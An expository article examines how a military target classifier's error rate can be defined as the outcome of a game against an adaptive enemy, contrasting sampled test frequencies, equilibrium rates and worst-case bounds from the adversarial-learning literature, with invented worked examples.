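# Classifier reliability as the outcome of a game between the fielder and an adaptive enemy

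## How an error rate can be the outcome of a game

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Armed forces use classifiers to sort radar, infrared and optical images into classes such as "target" and "not a target". They usually measure a classifier's reliability by its error rate, the share of inputs that it puts in the wrong class. Testers run the program on a set of labelled images and divide the number of mistakes by the number of images. The result reliably predicts the error rate in later use only if later images resemble the test images, and an enemy who wants to hide vehicles has a strong reason to make them differ.

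Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides, gives another way to define the number. One side, the fielder, chooses and deploys a classifier. The other side, the enemy, chooses or alters the inputs. The error rate is whatever results from the pair of choices, so anyone who asks how reliable the classifier is must also ask what both sides would do. (The literature also calls the fielder the defender, learner or leader, and the enemy the adversary, attacker, data generator or follower.)

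Much of this work goes back to research on spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated an e-mail filter and a spammer as two players, each with its own costs and gains. Their introduction lists similar contests, including aerial surveillance, "where targets are camouflaged with increasing sophistication". Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, call the paper seminal. However, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces evasion attacks further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In these attacks, an attacker alters the inputs of a deployed model so that it misclassifies them.

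### Misses, false alarms and the distribution behind them

A classifier that looks for targets can miss a real target (a false negative) or classify a non-target as a target (a false positive, or false alarm). The miss rate is the share of real targets missed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that set off an alarm. Either rate means little without the other, because a program that labels everything a target never misses. Lowering one rate can raise the other. In spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, when the penalty for each false alarm rose from 10 to 1,000, an ordinary filter's false alarms fell from 2 to 1 among 2,412 legitimate messages, but its misses rose from 94 to 165 among 481 spam messages.

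Both rates also depend on where the inputs come from. Write h for the classifier and D for the distribution of inputs, meaning a description of how often each kind of image, with its true class, turns up. The error rate is then

err(h, D) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y, for an image x with true class y taken at random from D.

The miss rate is the same probability computed only over real targets. The formula has two arguments, but a statement such as "this classifier has a 5% error rate" specifies only one.

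How much the second argument matters can be seen with no enemy around at all. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which are radar pictures of the ground that a sensor can take at night and in any weather. The images came from a public benchmark, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). The network learned from two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil. On images from those scenes that Shaya had held back from training, it named the right vehicle 96.8% of the time. On images from factory, urban and woodland scenes it managed 22.8%. So one program has an error rate of 3.2% and an error rate of 77.2%, and both are correct. (The 3.2% is perhaps a little flattering, since Shaya also used the held-back images to decide which version of the network to keep.)

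Part of the explanation is that the network had learned the scenery. Shaya trained a copy on images with the vehicle blanked out, and it still identified the missing vehicle in 75.6% of cases on familiar scenes, compared with 6.9% on new ones.

Nobody in that experiment was trying to fool the network. A factory yard is cluttered whatever program is used, and a fielder who expected factory yards could collect pictures of them. An enemy, however, can adapt the inputs to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for drifting data let the inputs change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier. In their simulation, a spammer who knew the filter and could add up to twenty well-chosen words to each message raised the filter's misses from 94 of the 481 spam messages to all 481.

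In the notation above, D has become a function of h. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes this as a move in a game. The inputs follow one distribution while the fielder trains the classifier, and the enemy transforms it into another before the classifier is used. The enemy incurs a transformation cost, which in a military setting could be money, effort or lost usefulness of the equipment. Brückner and colleagues remark that the fielder's real losses can't be calculated in practice because they depend on the second distribution, so their method uses an estimate based on the training data.

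### Two models and three enemy moves

The following example and its numbers are invented. A fielder has two classifiers for finding armoured vehicles. Model A relies on heat and model B on shape. Before a mission, the enemy can shield its vehicles' heat, disguise their shape or do neither, but it doesn't have time to do both. Suppose both models raise equally few false alarms, so only misses matter.

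| Miss rate | Enemy does nothing | Enemy shields heat | Enemy disguises shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (heat) | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Model B (shape) | 8% | 12% | 35% |

A test sample without countermeasures covers only the first column. In that sample A misses 5% of vehicles and B misses 8%, so a fielder who relies on it picks A. Adding some countermeasures to the sample may not change that choice. If 80% of the test vehicles are plain, 10% have heat shields and 10% have a disguise, A misses 9% and B misses 11.1%. Any error rate measured on a test sample is a weighted average along one row of the table, with weights chosen by the testers, whereas in a game the enemy chooses the weights.

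Suppose the enemy finds out which model it faces. Against A it shields heat and escapes 40% of the time. Against B it disguises shape and escapes 35% of the time. Each move is the enemy's best response, meaning the move that serves a player best given the other player's move. These escape rates are the models' worst-case errors, the highest miss rates that any enemy move in the table can cause. A fielder who expects the enemy to learn which model is in use should therefore choose B, although B looked worse on the plain sample.

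Game theorists call this outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. One side commits first, expecting the other to see the commitment and give its best response. In the extreme case, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. NIST calls this a white-box attack and says the main reason to study it is to test against worst-case adversaries. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

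If neither side can see the other's choice, one might look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side would gain by changing its own move alone. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines this for classifiers as a pair in which the classifier is the best one against the current attack and no other attack would fool it more. The table has no such pair. If the fielder uses A, the enemy shields heat. The fielder then switches to B, which misses only 12% when heat is shielded. The enemy responds by disguising shape, so the fielder goes back to A and the cycle repeats.

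It stops once the players are allowed to choose at random. Suppose the fielder chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and keeps the result secret. The expected miss rate then depends on the enemy's move as follows.

- Enemy does nothing: 5p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 3p
- Enemy shields heat: 40p + 12(1 − p) = 12 + 28p
- Enemy disguises shape: 10p + 35(1 − p) = 35 − 25p

The more often the fielder uses A, the better heat shielding works and the worse shape disguise works. The fielder's best p is the one at which the two work equally well:

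12 + 28p = 35 − 25p, so 53p = 23 and p = 23/53, or about 43%.

At that p, both countermeasures give a miss rate of 1280/53 percent, or about 24.2%. Doing nothing would give 6.7%, so the enemy will use a countermeasure. Raising or lowering p would push the miss rate for one of the countermeasures above 24.2%.

The enemy can do the same calculation. If it shields heat with probability q and otherwise disguises shape, model A misses 10 + 30q per cent and model B misses 35 − 23q per cent. These are equal at q = 25/53, where both are again 1280/53 per cent, or about 24.2%. The fielder can therefore keep the expected miss rate from going above this level whatever the enemy does, and the enemy can keep it from going below this level whatever the fielder does. This rate is called the value of the game. The two sides' random choices also form a Nash equilibrium.

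The two calculations give the same result because the example is a zero-sum game. Both sides care only about the miss rate, so a gain for one is exactly a loss for the other. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the best guarantee available to one player equals the best guarantee available to the other, provided that both may randomise. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses this theorem.

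The fielder has to keep the draw secret, but not the odds. Even if the enemy knows that the fielder uses A 23 times out of 53, it cannot raise the expected miss rate above 24.2%. If it can see which model came up, it will shield heat against A and disguise shape against B, and the expected miss rate rises to (23 × 40 + 30 × 35)/53, or 37.2%, which is worse than the 35% from using B every time. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a set of probabilities from drawing a move at random and then committing to it, because in the second case the other player sees the result of the draw. He also shows that in zero-sum games the best probabilities to announce in advance are the same ones that a player would use in a Nash equilibrium. So the 35% and the 24.2% both come from a fielder who moves first, but the enemy sees the model in the first case and only the odds in the second.

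A fielder who can use only one model cannot guarantee the 24.2% error rate. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) studies players who may spread their probabilities over only a limited number of options, a restriction under which von Neumann's theorem fails. In the invented example, the limit is one option. The lowest error rate the fielder can guarantee is then 35%, while an enemy that must choose without knowing the model can still guarantee only 24.2%. Where the error rate falls between those two figures depends on what the enemy finds out.

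The 24.2% is also an average over draws. On any single mission the fielder flies one model and the enemy has one countermeasure on its vehicles, so the miss rate is 40, 12, 10 or 35%.

### When the value is an error rate

The value of the game in the example is an error rate because the payoff is the error rate and the game is zero-sum. Researchers have built full theories on these two conditions. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) study a game in which the attacker may move every input by up to a fixed distance and tries to maximize errors, while the fielder tries to minimize them. They begin with a case small enough to work out by hand.

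Inputs are points on a line. Half belong to a negative class and sit at 0. The other half belong to a positive class and sit at −1 or +1, equally often. One classifier labels only points to the left of −1/2 as positive, and a second labels only points to the right of +1/2 as positive. Without an attacker, each gets a quarter of the inputs wrong because it misses the positive points on the other side. An attacker who can move every point by up to 1 can raise either classifier's error rate to 100%.

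Suppose the fielder now tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers. The attacker can still hide every positive point at 0, where both classifiers label it negative. But it must move each negative point either left or right, and in either case only one classifier gets it wrong, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4. The attacker must also toss a coin. If it always moved the negative points right, the fielder could always use the first classifier and reduce the error rate to 1/2. When both sides toss coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and the value of the game is 3/4.

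Meunier and colleagues then prove that the same is true of the general game. When both sides can randomise, the fielder's best guarantee equals the attacker's, though the fielder may be able to get arbitrarily close to the optimum without reaching it.

The small case also shows that the value of a game depends on which moves are permitted. A program that labelled every point negative would be wrong half the time, and no attack could make it worse. So the value is 3/4 only if the fielder is limited to the two classifiers in the example. Adding a third model or a fourth countermeasure to the invented table could likewise change the 24.2%. The value depends just as much on how far the attacker may move the points. If the attacker may not move them at all, the formula of Meunier and colleagues reduces to the ordinary error rate.

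### When the two sides want different things

In most real contests, the two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites. Brückner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who wants to make money from stolen account details, while an e-mail provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms. An army that hides its vehicles also has to pay for the netting, carry it and fight underneath it. The fielder may worry a good deal about false alarms that the enemy doesn't care about.

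In such a game, no single number exists that one side can guarantee as a ceiling and the other as a floor. Each side has its own payoff, measured in its own terms. The error rate is a by-product of the strategies that the two sides end up playing. It is called the equilibrium error rate, and the invented example can show how it differs from a value.

Keep the table of miss rates as it is, and suppose that shielding heat costs the enemy as much as ten percentage points of misses are worth to it. Disguising shape remains free. The fielder still wants only to keep misses down. If neither side sees the other's choice, the fielder's odds must again leave the enemy with no preference between its two countermeasures, and heat shielding is now worth ten points less:

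2 + 28p = 35 − 25p, so p = 33/53, or about 62%.

The fielder uses the heat-seeking model more often, because the enemy has become more reluctant to counter it. The enemy's odds stay at 25/53, since those odds make the fielder indifferent between A and B and the fielder's payoffs have not changed. The equilibrium miss rate is therefore still 24.2%, but the enemy's payoff after costs is only 19.4 points.

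The 24.2% is now a forecast about one particular opponent, rather than the guarantee against any opponent that an equilibrium provides in a zero-sum game. The forecast is only as good as the fielder's information about that opponent's costs. At the new odds, an enemy who ignored the cost and always shielded heat would cause a miss rate of 29.4%. The fielder could restore its guarantee by returning to the old odds, but those odds are no longer part of an equilibrium.

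The order of play now matters too. Suppose the fielder announces its odds in advance and sets p just below 33/53. The enemy then slightly prefers to disguise shape, and the miss rate is 35 − 25p, or about 19.4%. This is nearly five percentage points lower than when both sides choose simultaneously. In the zero-sum version the announcement made no difference, which agrees with Conitzer's finding that Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide in zero-sum games but can differ in other games.

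If the deductions for shielding and disguise are large enough, the equilibrium error rate returns to the figure from the plain test sample. Suppose shielding heat deducts 36 points from the enemy's payoff and disguising shape deducts 6. Against model A, shielding raises misses by 35 points and disguise raises them by 5, so either one leaves the enemy one point worse off than doing nothing. In equilibrium, the fielder uses A and the enemy does nothing, because neither gains by changing alone, and the error rate is 5%.

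Some games of this type are close enough to zero-sum to be solved as zero-sum games. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, the attacker gains a reward that depends on the attack chosen and loses a fixed amount if the classifier detects it. The defender loses the attacker's net gain, plus an additional amount for false alarms on innocent users. The attacker cannot affect the false-alarm loss, so adding an equal amount to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's choices. Dritsoula and colleagues call two games best-response equivalent when every player has the same best responses in both, and they use the zero-sum game to find the equilibria of the original.

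The twin's value adds up rewards, detection costs and false-alarm costs in the same units, so it is not an error rate. In the heat-shielding example, the zero-sum twin has a value of 19.4, and one has to calculate the miss rate of 24.2% separately by applying the equilibrium probabilities to the table.

A game with opposed but unequal interests may also have several equilibria, and these can have different error rates. Brückner and colleagues warn that if the two sides play strategies from different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either of them, so they spend much of their paper on conditions under which only one equilibrium exists. Where those conditions fail, two analysts could start from the same table and the same costs, make no mistakes, and report different equilibrium error rates for the same classifier.

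## The view that reliability is a frequency measured on a sample

Two testers who run the same classifier on the same images will count the same mistakes, whatever each believes about the enemy. This is a large part of the appeal of treating reliability as a frequency. The testers don't have to list the enemy's moves, assign values to them or guess what the enemy wants. They report the share of errors, along with a range of true error rates consistent with the count.

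The confidence interval around a measured frequency matters as much as the frequency itself. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council study of how the Pentagon tests new weapons, recommends a confidence interval for every performance estimate from an operational test, which is a trial under realistic conditions before full production. One of its examples is a missile with an average hit rate of 0.85 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.92. A buyer who sees only the 0.85 has no reason to ask whether the missile would still be worth having at 0.65.

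Testers can also compare rival systems easily by running them on the same sample of cases. When conditions such as the weather change between trials, the National Research Council suggests randomising or balancing which system goes first.

### What a clean record supports

The simplest interval is the one for a classifier that made no errors at all. Suppose its true miss rate is p and the testers show it n real targets. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, the probability that it recognises every target is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

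(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Logarithms give a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

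Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, taking it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for setting an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials.

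If a classifier recognises 300 armoured vehicles out of 300, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, on its miss rate, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would recognise all 300 only 4.9% of the time, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. To claim "below 0.1%", they would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. With 30 such trials, they could claim only "below 9.5%".

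The National Research Council also wants decision makers to know how often systems of different true quality would pass a test. Suppose the army accepts a classifier only if it misses none of 300 test vehicles. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 0.2% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 22% of the time. A very good classifier, with a rate of 0.1%, would pass about 74% of the time, so the rule would still reject it in about a quarter of attempts.

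The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to be cautious may backfire in later decisions. If two classifiers have no misses, one in 30 trials and the other in 300, a planner who enters 9.5% and 1% as their miss rates will treat the first as almost ten times worse, even though their records differ only in the number of trials. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the test results with whatever else is known about the system, and to be "candid" instead of conservative.

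### Three hundred images may not be 300 trials

The formula assumes independent trials, and images are often not independent. Suppose the 300 images came from 30 flights, and each flight photographed one vehicle ten times within a minute. Those ten images also share the same patch of ground and the same light. If the classifier always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the testers have effectively run 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

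The truth usually lies somewhere between those two figures. A record with no failures doesn't help testers locate it, because they need some failures to see whether failures come in clusters.

Shaya's radar experiment shows the same problem on a larger scale. Held-back images from the network's two familiar scenes would cover only two kinds of ground, however many a tester drew, and the network did far worse on other kinds.

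The usual remedy is to make the sample more like the conditions of use. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories recommend that assessors compare the test data with data from the place where the system will operate, and report results separately for subgroups that matter to its use. This helps with differences in terrain and weather. It helps less when small changes in the input change a model's output, a problem mentioned in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

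### Putting the enemy into the test mix

Defenders of sampling argue that a good test includes the enemy, in reply to critics who say that a sampled error rate ignores the enemy. The National Research Council lists countermeasures and enemy tactics among the factors that test planners should consider, along with terrain and time of day. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, considers the range of realistic threats when it judges whether a test is adequate.

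The testers then have to combine the results. If a missile must hit 80% of the time, the National Research Council explains, they can average its hit rates in separate scenarios, weighted by how often each scenario occurs and how much it matters militarily. (Only the first kind of weight gives a frequency. Once importance enters, the result is a score.)

As in the two-model example, the result is a weighted average whose weights the testers chose. In game terms, those weights are a strategy for the enemy, and the testers use the same strategy for every classifier they test. The confidence interval applies only to the miss rate against that strategy.

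Suppose the clean run of 300 vehicles included 240 plain ones, 30 with heat shields and 30 with disguised shapes. The upper limit on the miss rate is 1% for the whole mix but 9.5% for heat-shielded vehicles alone, because only 30 of them were tested. If the enemy decides to shield every vehicle, the limit that applies to the fielder rises from 1% to 9.5%, even though the classifier has made no new mistakes. For a countermeasure that nobody included, there are no trials, so the test can't rule out even a 100% miss rate.

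Running 300 trials against each countermeasure would triple the size of the test, and the National Research Council notes that the Pentagon typically can't afford to make separate results for each scenario a test objective. The larger test would also cover only countermeasures that somebody had thought of. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, finds that defences designed to stop known attacks do not work against novel ones.

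The weights are harder to defend than the list. The natural source for expected frequencies is the enemy's recent behaviour, which was a response to whatever the fielder was using at the time. In the two-model example, an enemy who faces model A shields heat, so a mix based on its recent behaviour would consist of heat-shielded vehicles. Model B would miss 12% of these in the test, but the enemy would soon switch to disguise and raise the miss rate to 35%.

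### Inputs that change because of the classifier

Testers have long known that data go out of date as new vehicles enter service, landscapes change and dirt collects on sensors. Smith and colleagues recommend that a system's owners periodically review its data for such "concept drift" and update the model when they find it. They rightly deal with evasion attacks separately. Dirt builds up on a lens at the same rate whichever program reads the image, so last month's buildup helps predict next month's. An enemy's countermeasures, however, may start to change only when the fielder introduces a new classifier, and how they change depends on the classifier.

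Dalvi and colleagues raised this objection to drift methods. *Performative Prediction* (2020) instead treats concept drift as the more general phenomenon, because drift can have any cause, and studies the special case in which the deployed model determines the distribution of inputs. Both descriptions seem right. A drift detector can register that inputs have changed without identifying the cause, but only after the change has happened, and the enemy's replies to a new model do not exist until the fielder deploys it.

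In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) write the distribution as D(h) because it depends on the classifier h. They call the resulting error rate, err(h, D(h)), the "performative risk".

Ordinary research on shifting data often assumes that the learner can get some examples from the new distribution. Kirev and colleagues say this assumption is not feasible when the choice of classifier determines the distribution. They count adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, as one such case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats generating adversarial examples as a process that produces a distribution determined by the deployed model.

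Sampling is still useful in this setting. Kirev and colleagues show that for some kinds of reaction, a tester who knows how the world will respond can calculate an unbiased estimate of the performative risk from the original data alone. One of their examples is a navigation app that predicts heavy traffic. With invented numbers, suppose the app labels 100 roads busy, and 80 of them would have been busy if nobody had seen the forecast. Drivers who see it stay away, and a quarter of those 80 roads clear. The app is now wrong about 40 roads instead of 20. A tester who knew that 80 labels were right in the original data and that a quarter of those roads would clear could have calculated this beforehand.

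For a military classifier, the equivalent of the quarter is a rule for how the enemy will respond to each model. Testers could use such a rule to correct a plain sample, but they would then be relying on a theory of the enemy, which sampling was supposed to make unnecessary. Kirev and colleagues show that no method of learning from the original data can succeed if there is no restriction on how the distribution can shift.

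### Inputs that do not react

Much of what a military classifier sees does not change in response to the classifier. Fog, rocks, farm buildings and civilian lorries are the same whatever software the fielder uses, and so are enemy units that don't know a program is examining them. Some camouflage may also belong in this group. A crew that hangs netting to hide from human observers would do so whichever program processed the images, so testers can sample the netting as they would sample the weather.

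Dalvi and colleagues build part of this reply into their own game. Legitimate messages come independently from a fixed distribution and the adversary cannot alter them, so a given filter's false-alarm rate stays at the level measured in the test, even as the spammer causes more misses. The same would hold for a target classifier unless the enemy set out decoys, which would change the non-targets too.

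For misses, the strength of the reply depends on how many targets react. Let r be the share of enemy vehicles whose crews adapt to the classifier, and suppose that the clean run of 300 came from vehicles like the rest. If every adapting vehicle escapes, the overall miss rate is at most

(1 − r) × 1% + r.

When r is 1%, the figure is about 2%, and the fielder has learned nearly everything from a plain test. When r is 10%, the figure is 10.9%, and almost all of it comes from vehicles the test did not represent. The enemy also decides which crews adapt, and would presumably start with the vehicles it least wants to lose.

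### When the two rates coincide

The sampled error rate can equal the equilibrium error rate for three different reasons, provided the testers use the classifier the fielder would use in equilibrium.

The enemy may leave its inputs unchanged because it doesn't know the classifier exists, has no time to respond, or would lose more than it gained by responding. In the notation of Kirev and colleagues, D(h) is then the same distribution D for every classifier h, and the problem reduces to ordinary classification. The adversary in Dalvi and colleagues' model looks for the lowest-cost change that would get an input past the filter, and makes it only if the cost is less than the gain. If no input can be changed at a net gain, the inputs in the field come from the same distribution as those in the sample.

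Alternatively, the enemy may react without changing the error rate. If a classifier misses the same share of vehicles under every countermeasure, the weights in the test mix don't affect the overall miss rate, because they add up to one. A fielder who randomises well can achieve a similar result. At the best odds in the two-model example, the expected miss rate is 24.2% for any mix of heat shielding and disguise.

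Finally, the testers may have sampled the enemy's actual reply, either because the classifier is in service and the enemy has finished adapting to it, or because a stand-in enemy behaves as the real one would. The count then estimates the equilibrium rate directly, but a different model might still have served the fielder better. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) distinguishes a stable model, which is the best choice against the inputs it provokes, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error after the inputs have changed in response to it. Stable models are generally not optimal. A fielder could correctly measure a stable model's error rate, find that no other model does better on the same inputs, and never learn that the enemy would have replied less effectively to a different model.

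## The view that reliability is the error guaranteed against any enemy move

A fielder who cannot predict how the enemy will reply to a new classifier can still ask how much damage the worst reply would do. On this view, a classifier's reliability is its worst-case error, and the best classifier is the one whose worst-case error is lowest. Suppose the enemy's permitted moves can produce any input distribution D in some set S. The fielder then looks for the classifier h that achieves

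min over h of [ max over D in S of err(h, D) ].

This is a minimax problem. The inner step finds the enemy move that causes the most error for each classifier, and the outer step picks the classifier for which that error is lowest. In the two-model example, the worst-case error is 40% for model A and 35% for model B, so the outer step selects B.

The best argument for this view is that the fielder needs to know little about the enemy. If no permitted move can push model B's miss rate above 35%, then no enemy limited to those moves can either. This is true whether the enemy wants to save its tanks or only to waste the fielder's missiles, and whether it has stolen the software or never heard of it. It is also true if the enemy picks its moves at random, because the expected miss rate is then an average of rates that are all at most 35%.

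Unlike an equilibrium error rate, a worst-case error does not depend on an estimate of the enemy's costs, which could be wrong. It also has only one value for a given classifier and list of moves, so two analysts using the same table should get the same result.

The guarantee holds only if the list of countermeasures is complete. If the enemy finds a fourth countermeasure that hides 60% of its vehicles from model B, the 35% guarantee was never true. The fielder has to work out what the enemy can physically do instead of what its motives are, which engineers may find easier.

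### One score and one threshold

Another invented example is small enough to solve completely. A program gives every object a score and reports a target when the score is above a threshold. Non-target scores follow N(−2, 1), a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Target scores follow N(2, 1), and the two kinds of object are equally common. Q(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds z. With the threshold at 0, halfway between the means, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both Q(2), so the average error is 2.3%.

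Now suppose that paint and netting let the enemy lower any target's score by up to 1. If the enemy uses the full reduction, target scores follow N(1, 1). With the threshold still at 0, the miss rate rises to Q(1), or 15.9%, while false alarms stay at 2.3%, for an average of 9.1%. A fielder who expects the paint and netting can move the threshold to −0.5, halfway between the two mean scores, −2 and 1. Both rates, and therefore their average, are then Q(1.5), or 6.7%.

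No other choice gives a better guarantee. Lowering scores by the full amount is never worse for the enemy, whatever the threshold. After that shift, the two bell curves cross at −0.5. Targets are more common above that point and non-targets below it, so any other rule would give some scores the label of the rarer class. The threshold at −0.5 and the full shift therefore form a Nash equilibrium without randomising, and 6.7% is the value of the game.

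The same calculation works for stronger enemies. The last column gives the error at the cautious threshold if the enemy does nothing.

| Largest cut in target scores | Error if threshold stays at 0 | Best threshold | Guaranteed error | Error if no attack comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 9.1% | −0.5 | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 26.1% | −1 | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 43.2% | −1.5 | 30.9% | 15.4% |

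Error averaged over equal numbers of targets and non-targets may be the wrong thing to minimise, because a patrol may pass hundreds of lorries for every tank. The fielder may therefore insist on a limit on false alarms. Farokhi (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, includes such a limit in the game. The enemy alters only the positive class, as a spammer can rewrite spam but not other people's emails, and tries to maximise misses. The fielder chooses a classifier to maximise detections while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. Since the miss rate and the detection rate add up to 1, the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, and the payoff at equilibrium is a miss rate.

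In the threshold example, a 2.3% ceiling on false alarms keeps the threshold at 0 and gives a guaranteed miss rate of 15.9%. Lowering the ceiling to 1% raises the threshold to about 0.33 and the guaranteed miss rate to 25%, even though the paint is the same.

The enemy in Farokhi's model can only apply a linear transformation and add random noise, which keeps the mathematics manageable. He notes that an enemy with more freedom could do at least as much damage. His equilibrium miss rate is therefore guaranteed only against enemies limited in this way.

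### The least error that any classifier could guarantee

Whether a cleverer classifier than a single threshold can get its error below 6.7% depends on the data and the enemy's moves. Two papers from 2019 show how to answer this without examining any particular classifier.

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) look for pairs of one target and one non-target that the enemy can alter until they look identical. A classifier must give the shared image a single label, so it gets one of the two wrong. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because a classifier that answers "target" with probability p misses the target with probability 1 − p and raises a false alarm with probability p, which still adds up to one error per pair on average.

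Suppose a test set has 100 targets and 100 non-targets, and the enemy can match 30 of the targets with 30 different non-targets in this way. Every classifier then makes at least 30 errors in 200, or 15%, in the worst case. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that if the fielder may use any classifier, the largest possible set of pairs gives exactly the lowest worst-case error, and some classifier achieves it. If the fielder must choose from a smaller family of classifiers, the figure is only a lower limit.

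For continuous distributions, counting pairs becomes a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. The usual picture is a heap of sand that somebody has to shovel into a hole of a different shape. Here, moving a grain from a target's position to a non-target's position is free if the enemy can make the two look identical, and costs 1 otherwise. If the enemy can move every input by a distance of up to ε, two inputs can meet in the middle whenever they are at most 2ε apart. Let T be the lowest total cost of moving one class onto the other. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that for two equally common classes

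lowest worst-case error = ½ (1 − T).

The quantity 1 − T is the share of each class that the enemy can pair off. The factor of one half appears because each pair produces one error across two objects. When the enemy can pair off everything, T is 0 and no classifier can guarantee an error rate below 50%.

For two normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ, Pydi and Jog find an explicit answer:

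lowest worst-case error = Q( (½(μ₁ − μ₀) − ε) / σ ),

provided that ε is less than half the distance between the means. Beyond that it is 50%. Their enemy moves both classes by up to ε, whereas the painted vehicles move by up to 1 and the non-targets stay put. The gap between the classes narrows by the same amount if each moves by 0.5, so ε = 0.5 and the formula gives Q(1.5), or 6.7%. In transport terms, the enemy can pair off 13.4% of each class. No program that works from this score can therefore guarantee a lower error than the simple threshold does. The fielder would need a different sensor, or a second look at each object.

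Bhagoji and colleagues also compared the limit with trained networks. They used three public collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10). From each collection they took two classes, with 2,000 training images per class. They measured the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, then used a standard matching algorithm to find the largest set of pairs within the enemy's reach. The networks had gone through adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the images so that the network learns to resist. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on the digits and the clothing and 97% accurate on the photographs.

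Under attack, the networks made more errors than the minimum set by the limit. The gap was especially large for the photographs, and it widened as the attacker's permitted distance grew. Past a certain distance, training stopped working. The true gap may be wider, because the attack's search can miss the most damaging alterations.

A fielder could use such a comparison to decide what to fix. If the limit is high, more training won't help. If the limit is low but the measured error is high, a better classifier exists in principle, although it's possible that nobody knows how to build it.

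A low limit is weak reassurance, however. For two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, Pydi and Jog found that the limit stayed at zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by 40/255 of the brightness range, five times the 8/255 common in tests on these images. It stayed at zero because a few thousand photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers, are mostly far apart. A classifier could in principle separate those photographs and still fail on new ones. When Pydi and Jog replaced each photograph with a broad spread of random variations on it, the limit for one size of attack rose from zero to 25%. Both figures depend on the photographs in the sample and on an assumption about what lies between them.

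*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport approach and derives further limits from the geometry of high-dimensional data. Pydi and Jog proved their formula only for two classes and did not know whether a similar one held for more. Their formula therefore covers a program that labels objects "target" or "not a target", but not one that has to name the type of vehicle.

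### When moving first costs the fielder nothing

In the threshold example, the fielder could publish the number −0.5 without losing anything. In the two-model example, letting the enemy see which model was in use raised the lowest error the fielder could guarantee from 24.2% to 35%. The two cases differ in how many classifiers the fielder can choose from.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved that when every classifier is available, a single deterministic one reaches the limit. The argument about pairs shows that no random mixture can go below it. So if there are two classes and the enemy cares only about errors, the fielder gains nothing from secrecy or randomising.

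This changes when the fielder must choose from a restricted list of classifiers. In the three-point example of Meunier and colleagues, the attacker can make any positive point coincide with any negative one, so T is 0 and the limit is 50%. Tossing a coin between two classifiers, with an error of 75%, helped only because the list left out the classifier that labels everything negative, which reaches the limit on its own.

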